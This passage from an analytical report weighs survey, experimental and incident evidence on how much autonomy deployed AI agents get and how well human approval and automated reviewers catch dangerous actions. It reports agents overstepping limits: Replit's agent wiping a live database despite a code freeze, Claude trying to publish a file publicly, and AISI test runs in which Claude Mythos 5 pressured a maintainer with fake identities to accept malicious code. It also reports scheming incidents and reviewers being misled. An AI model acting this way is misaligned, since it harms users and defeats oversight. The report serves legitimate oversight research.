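VentureBeat's data still offers a plausible reason for caution. Among respondents whose organisations test their AI before release, 61% said that within the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. It would be sensible for a firm with that experience to keep a human check between testing and live use. The survey doesn't show whether those firms are the ones that became more cautious.

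KPMG's jump from 22% to 67% looks more dramatic but is weaker evidence. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026), 64% of technology leaders had already identified high-risk uses where agents could not decide autonomously. If the 22% comes from the second quarter, as the October release date implies, the share fell from 64% to 22% and then rose to 67%, ending the three quarters close to where it began.

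The dip is more likely to reflect a change in KPMG's respondents, or in how they answered the question, than a change in firms' policies. KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) drew on 100 leaders of American technology organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. With two samples of that size, chance alone could move the figure by about 12 points, but not by 45. It is also unlikely that some two-fifths of large technology firms dropped their prohibitions in the spring and restored them by the autumn.

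An earlier KPMG survey shows how that can happen. In the third quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) asked leaders across industries how they were managing the risks of agents, and compared their answers with the previous quarter's:

| Answer | Previous quarter | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet comfortable with autonomous agents, and will require a human in the loop | 45% | 61% |
| No access to sensitive data without human oversight | 45% | 63% |
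| A person validates outputs but doesn't oversee each action | 25% | 42% |
| Looking to use agents from trusted technology providers | 55% | 74% |

All four answers rose by 16 to 19 points, although the first describes tight control and the third fairly loose control. The simplest explanation is that respondents ticked more boxes. A reader who saw only the first row would conclude that firms had lost confidence in agents over the summer.

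### Are firms letting go?

In JumpCloud's figures, prior human review fell by 15 points and full autonomy rose by 15, as if one had replaced the other. Another 44% of organisations let the agent act first and had software check the action afterwards.

The categories in JumpCloud's survey add up to 95%. If they don't overlap, about 70% of the organisations surveyed let agents take high-risk actions without prior human review. In VentureBeat's August survey, only 32% of organisations with agents let them make even low-risk changes to live systems without such review. Both figures are very unlikely to be right for the same kind of firm and the same kind of action.

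The likely explanation is that Krishna applies "high-risk" to any action inside critical databases, live systems and communication platforms, however little harm it could do. An agent that posts a meeting reminder in a company chat would therefore count as taking a high-risk action. Krishna also gives no sample size, and the article promotes a report by a company that sells tools for managing agents' access. The rise may be real, but it doesn't show that a quarter of organisations let agents take dangerous actions on their own.

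The EY survey is more useful because it is larger and covers some specific actions. Agents could initiate financial transactions at 21% of organisations and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Far more, 41%, said that agents could make or approve "material" decisions, but respondents could interpret "material" for themselves. Organisations more often used agents for lower-risk internal work (83%) and tasks involving customers (60%).

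Even the specific questions can be ambiguous. An agent that "initiates" a payment may only fill in the form and send it to an accountant, like the refund agent that waits for a click. This is also a single survey, so it measures the level in late 2026 but not whether that level is rising.

EY counts an organisation among the 6% with full controls only if it can monitor its agents, detect problems and recover from them, across most or all of its agents. Many of the other 94% have some controls. Of all respondents, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% had real-time oversight of most or all agents.

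### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement arises because many surveys ask whether an organisation has at least one agent of some kind, and large organisations have many agents. Suppose that companies run 20 agents each, and that each agent independently has a 10% chance of working without human oversight. About 88% of these companies (1 − 0.9²⁰) would truthfully report having an unsupervised agent, even though about 90% of their agents were supervised.

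EconoTimes describes an EY poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at large American public companies, in which 85% of those using agents said that some systems worked without real-time human involvement. In a larger EY survey, 99% reported a problem or near miss with an agent in the past year that required someone to step in or fix it. EY did not ask how serious the problems were. Both figures would rise as companies added agents, even if each agent kept the same permissions and made no more mistakes than before.

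Definitions of autonomy differ just as much. Vanson Bourne's question grouped acting within set rules without routine review with finishing whole processes without any approval. It also covered software other than agents, including robotic process automation, an older type that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. Companies buy it so that nobody has to approve each step.

The results are suspiciously similar across these categories. Virtual agents and other conversational AI scored 59%, predictive analytics, process automation and language processing each scored 56%, and standalone tools that write text or code scored 54%. These technologies do very different things, so if the scores reflected real approval rules, they should differ by more than five points. Managers may have been reporting a general impression that their AI runs on its own. Pogorelec similarly says that the answers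 reflect what managers believe is running.

Seniority also affects the answers. In VentureBeat's July survey, 88% of decision-makers said their organisations allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them, compared with roughly 65% of other respondents. In August the figures were about 61% and 50%. The figures for other respondents are estimates, which assume that decision-makers made up the same share of organisations with agents as of the whole sample. Decision-makers may know more about their company's plans, or they may think those plans are further along than the engineers do.

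Stack Overflow surveyed people closer to the work, and they described much tighter control. In that survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents finish tasks without intervention, and 60% said agents were blocked from making unapproved changes to systems. But workers' accounts also need checking. Claude Code's usage logs show that most command-line users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a command. A programmer who does this can still step in before the task is finished, so she could truthfully answer "rarely" while approving almost none of the agent's individual actions.

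The mix of users also changed. In Stack Overflow's survey, workplace use of agents rose from 31% to 59% in a year. If the two samples are comparable and nobody stopped using agents, almost half of the users in 2026 were new. As with Claude Code's median turn length, cautious newcomers could keep the 63% figure high even while established users loosen control.

Many of the organisations behind these surveys have something to sell. JumpCloud benefits if readers worry about uncontrolled agents. EY advises companies on governing AI, and its two press releases suit that business. In September, EY (2026) announced that autonomous AI was outpacing oversight, and in December that organisations with connected controls were more likely to report savings. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the 2025 Harvard survey. These interests don't make the numbers false,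 but they do affect which questions companies ask and which answers they put in the headline. A company that sells controls also has little reason to publicise a quarter in which nothing changed.

### More permissions and more prohibitions

Even perfect surveys could show autonomy rising and prohibitions spreading at the same time. Suppose the refund retailer's employees approve every refund in January. By June, the agent pays refunds of up to $200 by itself, and the retailer has banned it from accusing customers of fraud. The retailer would now report both that its agent acts without human approval and that it has banned autonomous decisions in some high-risk cases.

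In this example the new ban does not reduce the agent's autonomy, because the agent never had permission to accuse anyone. Companies often write such rules when they start using agents seriously. KPMG's figures for the first quarter of 2026 are consistent with this. In technology, 80% of organisations were deploying agents and 64% had identified prohibited uses. Across all industries, KPMG put deployment at 54%, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that 43% had prohibited uses. Both groups had about 80 organisations with prohibitions for every 100 deploying agents. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that prohibitions spread along with agents, which makes their spread poor evidence that firms are turning against autonomy.

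Controls may make firms more willing to let agents act without prior approval. In the EY survey, 54% of organisations with full controls were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Only about 105 organisations had full controls, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

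Controls aren't necessarily the cause. An ambitious company might invest in both controls and autonomy, and an executive who is optimistic about the company's AI might answer yes to both questions. There is some sign that the controls work, but the advantage is modest. Among organisations that had seen an agent act incorrectly, 77% of those with full controls said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others.

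A company that can catch and reverse a mistaken payment loses less by allowing the payment without approval, so it has a reason to switch from approving each action to monitoring.

KPMG's survey results may show such a shift, from approving actions to checking results. The share of organisations where people validate outputs without overseeing each action rose from 25% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. For the first quarter of 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported that nearly 60% planned to have people validate outputs. The trend is tentative because KPMG's figures fluctuate so much. Validation may also be less thorough than it sounds. In Vanson Bourne's poll, 45% of managers believed that their people used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable.

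### Which results hold up

The best-supported finding is that most organisations in 2026 still kept people involved in consequential work. Answers about specific actions are fairly consistent. Roughly a fifth of organisations let agents initiate payments or sign contracts, and about a third of organisations with agents let them make some low-risk changes to live systems without review. The share that bar agents from sensitive data without human oversight has also been steady since it jumped in mid-2025. KPMG put it at 63% in the third quarter of that year, 60% in the fourth, and 62% among technology firms in early 2026.

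Pan and colleagues' baseline is also reliable, within its wide margin of error, because the respondents had built the systems and were asked for a number. No later survey repeats the measurement. Comparing its 68% with Stack Overflow's 63% doesn't show that little has changed, because the first figure comes from counting steps in deployed systems and the second from developers' impressions of how often they step in.

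The evidence for changes over time is much weaker. The surge in prohibitions that KPMG reports disappears when the first quarter is included. The rise in autonomy that JumpCloud reports depends on a loose definition and an unknown sample. The fall that VentureBeat reports is the most credible change, since it also appears among decision-makers alone, but it covers only one month and may consist mostly of abandoned plans. Growth in the use of agents is better supported, but it is weak evidence of how much freedom each agent gets.

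The gap between willingness and practice in the EY survey may be the most informative one for a forecast. Across its two groups combined, about 34% of organisations were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, while 21% let agents initiate them at all. If even half of that difference turned into permission by 2031, autonomy over payments would grow substantially. But in July VentureBeat's respondents were also planning to give agents more freedom, and by August far fewer of them were. Executives' willingness is a reason to expect some growth in autonomy, but it is weaker evidence than a payment system that already lets agents spend money without approval.

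## Experiments on human approval and automated review

Usage logs and surveys can show that a person approved an agent's action, but not whether she would have stopped a bad one. An experiment can test this by showing her a bad action and recording what she does. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026 as evidence for replacing most of Claude Code's permission prompts with the automated reviewer in auto mode.

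### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Claude Code asked them for permission as they worked, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested the automated reviewer on the same commands.

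The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers rarely caught commands that the automated reviewer missed. They blocked 15% of the commands it blocked and only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

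The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat throughout. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that software which refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than software which refers five hundred, because the person's attention runs out. The experiment gives some support to that idea, but it also suggests that referring fewer actions would not prevent most of the failures, because testers who had seen few prompts, and had not had time to tire, still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

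### Would people do better on their own projects?

People would probably catch more harmful commands in their own projects than Anthropic's testers did. A tester loses nothing if a command wipes a database she will never use again, and she doesn't know the project well enough to notice that a command is out of place. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, which is where Anthropic's testers were working, and 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests.

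The same survey suggests that many developers are not careful in general. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

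People did much better in a different kind of experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who approved or denied each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it required, so they were clearly not approving everything automatically.

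Several things may explain the difference. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, and there were only 18 of them. Reducing the number to ten didn't help. In another group, a model approved eight routine actions itself and referred the rest, including all the overreach, to participants, who blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The overreach was also mild enough that some people may have wanted it. Nearly nine in ten of those who ruled on every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

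Yan also let people set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. Most chose "ask me" for most kinds, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. People who set rules blocked less overreach than those who ruled on every action, but felt just as much in control. Executives who tell survey companies that their staff oversee agents well may be overestimating that oversight in the same way.

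A developer working on her own project would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but to match the automated reviewer she would have to catch more than six times that share. Anthropic sells the product and designed both the reviewer and the test, so the test commands may have suited the reviewer's rules. Still, the gap is so large that the reviewer is probably better than a typical user at spotting obviously dangerous commands, though there is much less reason to think it is better than a careful user.

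### What a plan shows and a command hides

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, partly because a command can be very hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains.

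A plan describes what the agent is going to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. Suppose the retailer in the refund example asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and the agent plans to match customers by surname. Anyone reading the plan would object, because it would merge the records of different people. The later approval prompts would show only requests to run a script and update a database, and these would look much the same if the agent were matching customers correctly.

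*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a subtler case from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance that fly was close to the group average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. A reviewer looking for dangerous commands would have found none to block. A biologist could have caught the shortcut in the agent's plan if the plan had mentioned it. The laboratory caught it only by going back through the agent's work.

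A plan approved in advance can't cover problems that arise later. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt. Approving a plan wouldn't have prevented the attempt, because no sensible plan would have listed that step.

The 39% figure also overstates how alert people are to danger. Rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different one, and users might dislike many of the choices in a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

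### How the automated reviewer works

Most actions never reach the automated reviewer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code automatically lets the agent read and search files, edit files inside the project and do anything the user's narrower allow-rules cover. The reviewer checks the rest, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, which makes it harder for the agent's arguments or instructions hidden in a web page to sway the decision.

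The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, choosing to block when in doubt. Before blocking an action, it checks again, reasoning through whether the user really authorised it. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff, this second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. The low rate of false alarms matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would also have scored well on the 1,053 dangerous commands.

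The second look also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the full process missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive user should make this judgement better than the software, because she knows what she meant.

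When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running without an interface where a user can respond, it stops. The user therefore gets fewer but more important requests, and may have to decide about work they haven't been following.

OpenAI has built something similar for Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from inside the company in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can do little harm. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and blocked 7, and only 3 of the blocked actions ended with a question to the user. Trębacz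 and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security.

### From option to default in five months

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team plan customers. Its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it only in isolated environments. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans, while larger organisations initially had to opt in. On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. In outside tests that Anthropic arranged, few or none of the attacks got past auto mode, although in one test the newest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

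Even enthusiastic users still review some work manually. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding still checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

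Anthropic chose these customers, so they are weak evidence about users in general. But they are giving agents more freedom in routine work while withholding it where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

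These percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose that 24 in every 10,000 sessions contain serious harm under either kind of review, and that the systems flag all of them. If the systems flag 380 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 1,000 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions contain serious harm, even though both kinds of review are equally safe. This could happen if, for example, a blocked action made the systems more likely to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

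The two groups of users may also have been doing different work. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and if many people behave like the Gusto engineer, manual sessions include more work on live systems, where it is easiest to do serious damage. Manual approval would then look worse even if it were just as safe. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode didn't cause a wave of serious accidents, but it can't show that auto mode more than halved them.

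### Testing whether approval is real

The experiment shows that one kind of human approval works badly, but that isn't a reason to give up on human oversight. Passi and Singh argue that a person can step in effectively only if she understands what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Without these, they say, oversight is nominal. More information isn't enough by itself. They cite a five-agent system that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They want developers to show users the few details that reveal a problem, and employers to give reviewers enough time, expertise and authority to act.

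Their cases come from one laboratory and are stronger evidence of why oversight fails than that better designs would succeed. Yan's results offer some support for better designs, since people blocked far more when prompts described consequences in plain words, but Yan didn't test the wording separately.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms now let people review plans, change a proposed action before it runs and redirect an agent partway through a task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve. A programmer supervising her own agent does benefit, because every refusal delays her project.

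*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting banks' agents into tiers by autonomy. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. To claim T2, a firm would have to show from its logs that reviewers take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent would count as T3 even if its software has an approval button.

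None of these measures is reliable alone. Even a perfect reviewer will approve almost every request if almost all of them are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, but it blocked 90% of the cases in a test set of agents overstepping their instructions. Approval time is easy to fake, since an employee can wait ten seconds before clicking.

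Hsu and colleagues therefore also suggest planting incorrect proposals, blocking them before they take effect and counting how many the reviewer catches. This would turn something like Anthropic's experiment into a routine check. It is the most convincing of their tests because it measures whether people catch mistakes. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what scores should count as real approval, or whether planted errors predict how reviewers will handle unusual real ones. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish staff.

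If a bank ran such a test and got a result like Anthropic's, it would have to improve its reviewers' working conditions, restrict the agent or admit that the agent was already acting largely alone. The last option would be the cheapest for low-risk work, and could lead the bank to replace its reviewers with software.

### When software replaces the click

Replacing permission prompts with an automated reviewer raises an agent's granted autonomy, but the change in its effective autonomy depends on how carefully the person had been reviewing the prompts. At the experiment's rates, people would let an agent carry out 864 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer would let it carry out 110. If most of those human approvals were reflexive, the agent loses effective autonomy over dangerous actions despite gaining formal permission. Little changes for harmless actions that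 nobody was reading.

The effect is the opposite for a careful user. She no longer scrutinises the agent's actions, so its effective autonomy rises along with its granted autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

The number of dangerous commands that get through also depends on how much work agents do. The reviewer lets through about an eighth as many as the testers did, so the total would rise only if agents attempted about eight times as many. Judging by output, that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more code changes than others. But Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, and the Nuro engineer runs three or four sessions at once and leaves some going overnight. If that becomes normal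 by 2031, agents could take more dangerous actions without human scrutiny than they did in 2026, even with a reviewer that catches most of them.

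## Incident records and how deployers respond to failures

A retailer whose agent pays out thousands of dollars in mistaken refunds has an immediate reason to restrict it. Public records of real agent failures provide some evidence of how deployers respond, though it is thin. They are even weaker evidence of whether agents are becoming riskier to leave alone, because they contain almost nothing about the agents that worked properly.

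### What each dataset counts

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gathered 602 candidate reports from incident databases, security advisories, court records, the press and other sources. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action itself, and in 81 of those (24%) somebody suffered a real consequence. Most of the rest are warnings, such as when researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a customer who had lost any.

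The 24% depends mostly on how many warnings researchers publish, so it is not the chance that an agent's failure does harm. Across the whole registry, 285 records come from researchers who reported or demonstrated a flaw, and only 5 of these involved harm. Another 202 come from real attacks and accidents, of which 179 involved harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the percentage to 40%.

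Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started from 3,754 entries in two public repositories and kept 695 failures that arose between a deployed system and a person using or encountering it. They classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each thing the system did, and 242 as high autonomy. The low-autonomy group includes many chatbots, such as the Bing chatbot that told a journalist it loved him, and chatbots that can only talk are barely agents. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the entries they had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests about 230 more remain in the repositories.

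Other researchers looked for failures that never reach the news. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They used AI models to pick out posts with screenshots or transcripts of an AI system working against its user's intentions, hiding what it was doing, or both. They found 698 distinct incidents and gave 516 of them the lowest qualifying score, which was for cases with partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility.

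METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a much smaller list, covering 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, and 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its models. Developers that publish more about their failures will therefore appear more often, and METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

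The data-security company Cyera used a Claude model and manual review to sort 7,246 public reports, and found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's live systems with no attacker involved (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*).

| Collection | Entries | What one entry is | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 487 | A disclosed event, attack campaign or security flaw | Security advisories, researchers, press, courts |
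| Wang and colleagues | 695 | A failure between a deployed AI system and a person | Two public incident repositories |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | 698 | An AI system apparently defying or deceiving its user | Posts on X |
| METR | 44 | An agent clearly acting against its user's intention | METR's tests and developers' reports |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 | Harm to a company's live systems without an attacker | Incident databases, press, online threads |

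These totals can't be added because the collections overlap and use different units. The OECD's incident monitor groups all 698 incidents from X into a single record, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists accidents and safety tests alongside cases where hackers deliberately used agents. A hacker's agent may be doing exactly what its user permits, so these cases are little help in judging whether a retailer should trust its own agent.

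Companies know about far more incidents than any of these collections contain. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. The companies also have better evidence about each one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says that public reports leave out sensitive material such as an agent's activity logs, and recommends that developers and deployers keep this material for investigators. Without the logs, an outsider often can't tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions or the deployer had set them too broadly.

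### Why a rising count doesn't show a rising rate

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 incidents from January to November 2025, followed by a jump that began in December. They argue that the increase followed new permissions rather than new models, because companies had begun letting coding agents act unattended. They may be right, but they didn't record how many agents were running or what each was allowed to do, so the increase could also have come from companies using more agents with the same permissions.

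The count also has smaller problems. Deletion accounts for 65 cases in the text but 69 in the accompanying chart. Cyera sells controls for the kind of damage it counted, and Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic cases. The jump in December probably reflects a real change in what people reported, but it is weak evidence that agents had become more dangerous.

Suppose that agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and people report 100 incidents. The next year, agents carry out 100 million tasks and people report 500 incidents. The number of reported incidents has grown fivefold, but the rate has halved, from 10 per million tasks to 5.

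Reporting habits matter as well. In general,

reported incidents = tasks × incidents per task × share of incidents reported.

In the example, the true incident rate per task halved only if the share of incidents reported stayed the same. It fell to a quarter if people became twice as likely to report an incident, and didn't change if they became half as likely.

A retailer deciding whether to let its agent pay refunds should care about the incident rate for that kind of work, but a newspaper or a legislator may respond to the total number of incidents, which has still grown fivefold. Agents could therefore face new restrictions even as each task became safer.

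The same problem affects the most striking trend in the public data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that seemed to report such behaviour, credibly or not, rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But agent use was also growing very fast. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, appeared only in November 2025. If agent use grew 4.9-fold over those months, that would be enough to explain the rise without any change in how agents behave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed but didn't.

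For database deletions, the right denominator would be the number of sessions in which an agent could delete a live database, split by whether a person had to approve the deletion. Someone would also have to detect deletions consistently, whether or not the victim complained. Only AI developers and cloud companies could supply most of this data. Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls shows that a company can estimate how often its agents take a given kind of action, but it didn't link those actions to outcomes. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public page for Kumar and colleagues' data, lists regulators and insurers among its intended users but carries a warning that it has no such base rates.

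### Do more autonomous agents do more harm?

In the registry, the share of records with real harm rises steeply with autonomy. It is 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. A deployer might conclude that approval prompts prevent most harm. The pattern nearly disappears, however, once researchers' warnings are set aside:

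| Autonomy shown in the event | All records | Real attacks and accidents | Of these, with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 6 |
| Needed approval | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 | 30 |

Attacks and accidents commonly caused harm at every level of autonomy, as expected, since someone thought them worth reporting. The fully autonomous group has a high overall share of records involving harm mainly because it contains fewer warnings from researchers. Only two attacks or accidents involved systems that needed approval. That could mean approval works, few such systems were in use, or their failures were too small to report. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, draw no conclusion about the effect of autonomy.

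Wang and colleagues found all 12 of their failure types at both levels of autonomy, but one was heavily concentrated among the more autonomous systems. Of the 60 cases in which people could see a problem but had no time to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A human on the loop can't intervene that quickly, so either a safeguard has to block the action beforehand or the company has to be able to undo it.

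### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. It ran destructive commands anyway and wiped the live database, then reported, "I deleted the entire database without permission." The AI Incident Database lists Lemkin, SaaStr, the people who used the database and other developers relying on Replit among those harmed.

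Kumar and colleagues class the agent as semi-autonomous because Lemkin had given it a coding task and it issued several consequential commands without asking him to approve each one. Lemkin had imposed the code freeze through a typed instruction, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs such a prohibition against its other instructions, whereas a real boundary would stop it regardless of what it decided.

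Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the publicity forced Replit to update its agent. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company was separating development databases from live ones and working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. Separating the databases limits what the agent can reach while it works, but doesn't require a person to approve each command. The planning mode reduces autonomy only for users who choose it.

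Other companies continued to have similar accidents. Deletion was the largest group of serious cases that Halamish and Tokarev found, and in almost all of them a coding agent could run destructive commands without a confirmation step. Some deployers were still allowing this long after Replit's failure had been widely reported, though the collection can't show how common it is.

### The AI Security Institute's test

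In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran seven models through 122 attempts in total, with access to the open internet and with the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, to measure everything the models could do.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of those runs, in which agents acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance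 prevented it.

The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then ended every run within an hour. Before then, nobody had been monitoring the agents in a way that would have detected the activity. AISI had allowed the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough.

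Unlike the public collections, this test has a known number of runs, so a failure rate can be calculated. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate can't be applied to a company's refund agent, because the safeguards were off and errors in some of the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The runs also weren't independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The count depends on the unit here too, since the AI Incident Database records the whole episode as one incident, while AISI counts 10 runs and 19 actions.

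AISI immediately disabled internal access to its most capable models. In the longer term, it plans to limit which parts of the internet agents can reach, require a reason before granting any internet access, and monitor runs live with software that can flag or block an action. Agents in these tests will still work through many steps without asking anyone, but they will have access to less of the internet, and someone should notice sooner if they go wrong.

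### OpenAI's pauses

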